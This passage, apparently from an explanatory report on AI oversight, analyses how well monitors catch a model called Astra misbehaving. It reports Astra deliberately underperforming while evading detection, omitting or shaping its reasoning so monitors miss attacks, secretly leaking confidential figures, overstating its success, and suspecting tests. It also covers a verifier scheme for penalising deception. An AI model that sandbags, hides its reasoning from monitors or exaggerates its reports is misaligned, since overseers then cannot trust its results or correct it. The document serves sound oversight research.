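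OpenAI scores the monitors by g-mean², which is the hit rate multiplied by the share of clean cases that the monitor passes. The original monitor in the running example scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and so does the more suspicious one described earlier, although their clean results can justify different decisions. The score is useful for comparing models, but an overseer needs to know both rates.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those limited to actions. But both kinds of monitor that read the reasoning scored lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning or output. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in the reasoning-only scores to Astra writing shorter reasoning, or sometimes none, so the monitor lacked the evidence it needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important facts about the release.

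The action-only monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, this was because Astra's answers acknowledged a hint more openly. In another task, both models were secretly passing on confidential figures, and Astra was worse at hiding them. A higher monitor score therefore doesn't always mean a model is more honest.

### When the model tries to avoid detection

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and measured how often monitors caught it. Even without the false-alarm rates, these results limit how strongly a clean result can count as evidence that there is no fault. If a monitor catches a share d of faults, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is at most 1/(1 − d), and it equals that only when there are no false alarms. The table applies this limit to the running example's prior of 0.80, treating each kind of misbehaviour as the fault.

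| What Astra was told to do | What the monitor read | Share detected | Highest posterior after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target | Reasoning only | 100% | 1 |
| Do badly on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection | Reasoning only | Under 11% | 0.818 |
| Do badly on coding tasks | Everything | Under 50% | 0.889 |
| Do badly on coding tasks and avoid detection | Everything | 2.1% | 0.803 |

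In the last three rows, a clean result could not reach the threshold of 0.90 even with a false-alarm rate of zero. The monitor in the last two rows was the first layer of the system OpenAI uses in production.

These monitors have to distinguish deliberate failure from honest failure, which is hard to do from actions alone. An overseer who only needs to know whether code works can test it, whatever the model intended. But a developer testing what the model can do needs to know whether it failed on purpose.

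Conspicuous actions were much easier to catch. A monitor that read everything caught every successful attack on the planted target, even when Astra had been told to hide its reasoning. Just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning lowered the reasoning-only monitor's detection rate. After being told this, Astra carried out some successful attacks without any written reasoning.

Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that this ability fell with further training and judged it unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. In Astra, however, it rose during reinforcement learning,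 and OpenAI doesn't yet know why.

AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When Astra secretly worked on harder problems that required written reasoning, a monitor that read everything always noticed.

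All of this shows what Astra can do when told to misbehave. When nobody told it to, OpenAI found that it broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor and colleagues reached a similar view of monitoring in general before Astra's release. They call written reasoning the most informative current signal but expect it to become less reliable, and they consider monitoring actions necessary but not sufficient.

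### Checking the monitor's evidence

A monitor can also be wrong about what it claims to have found. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a third program, a verifier, that checks the monitor's claims. The agent first does its task. The monitor reads the full record and either describes a deception or says there was none. The verifier then compares this claim with the record and gives the monitor a score V:

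- +c if the monitor correctly exposes a deception that the record supports
- 0 if it correctly says that there was none
- −c if it misses a deception or makes an unsupported accusation

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty, λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is always right and the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by deceiving, the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate in every equilibrium.

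The verifier can make small errors. When the agent is honest, the monitor scores 0 for saying so and −c for a false accusation, a difference of c. If the verifier's average score for any claim is off by at most ε, errors in opposite directions can narrow that difference by up to 2ε, so the right answer still scores higher as long as ε is less than c/2. When the agent has deceived, the difference is 2c, which leaves more room for error. The penalty must also remain large enough after allowing for the verifier's errors.

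The monitor does need to be good, though. Under this scoring rule, a missed deception gives the monitor −c, which adds λc to the agent's reward. If the monitor catches a share d of deceptions, the average penalty for deceiving is

λc(2d − 1)

A monitor that catches fewer than half of deceptions therefore rewards the agent, on average, for deceiving. At the running example's 70% detection rate, deceiving carries an average penalty of 0.4λc. Li and colleagues update the monitor faster than the agent during training so that the monitor can keep up with new kinds of deception.

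The tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, search and shopping tasks. The method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best alternative in role-playing. In the other two settings, it improved success without deception by 15.3% and 39.8%. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. These figures describe the agents' behaviour after training, so an overseer can't use them to decide how often to believe a particular flag.

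### Rare faults and false alarms

Serious faults may be far rarer than the one in five assumed in the running example. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of faulty outputs and flags 1% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct.

The flag is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 8.3%. But an overseer with H = 9 should accept even the flagged outputs, because 91.7% of them are sound. Rejecting them makes sense only if accepting a faulty output loses more than about 11 times what accepting a sound one gains. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right.

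When a monitor flags an output, checking it again is often better than rejecting it immediately. As in the earlier example of a rare disease, two independent flags are much more convincing than one. If a second, independent monitor has the same error rates, about 89% of the outputs that both flag are faulty. The second monitor has to examine only the 1,089 outputs flagged by the first, but the pair misses 19 faults, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone. OpenAI uses a similar layered system, with a first layer designed to catch more and a priority rating that determines whether to alert its security team.

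In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, the base rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. Even if all 34 flags were wrong, the false-alarm rate for serious misbehaviour would be about 0.063%, far below the 1% in the example. The monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks. OpenAI's typical examples of this are overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, both of which are faults in the AI's own reports.

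Astra received 34 serious flags, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, with no false alarms, the true numbers would be about 81 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for Astra, a fall of 30%.

An overseer needs a supply of known faults to measure the detection rate. If 1 output in 1,000 has a fault, finding 30 natural faults would require thoroughly examining about 30,000 outputs, so researchers usually plant faults or instruct models to misbehave. But a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Even in OpenAI's simulation, which used real tasks, Astra's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from a mix of models.
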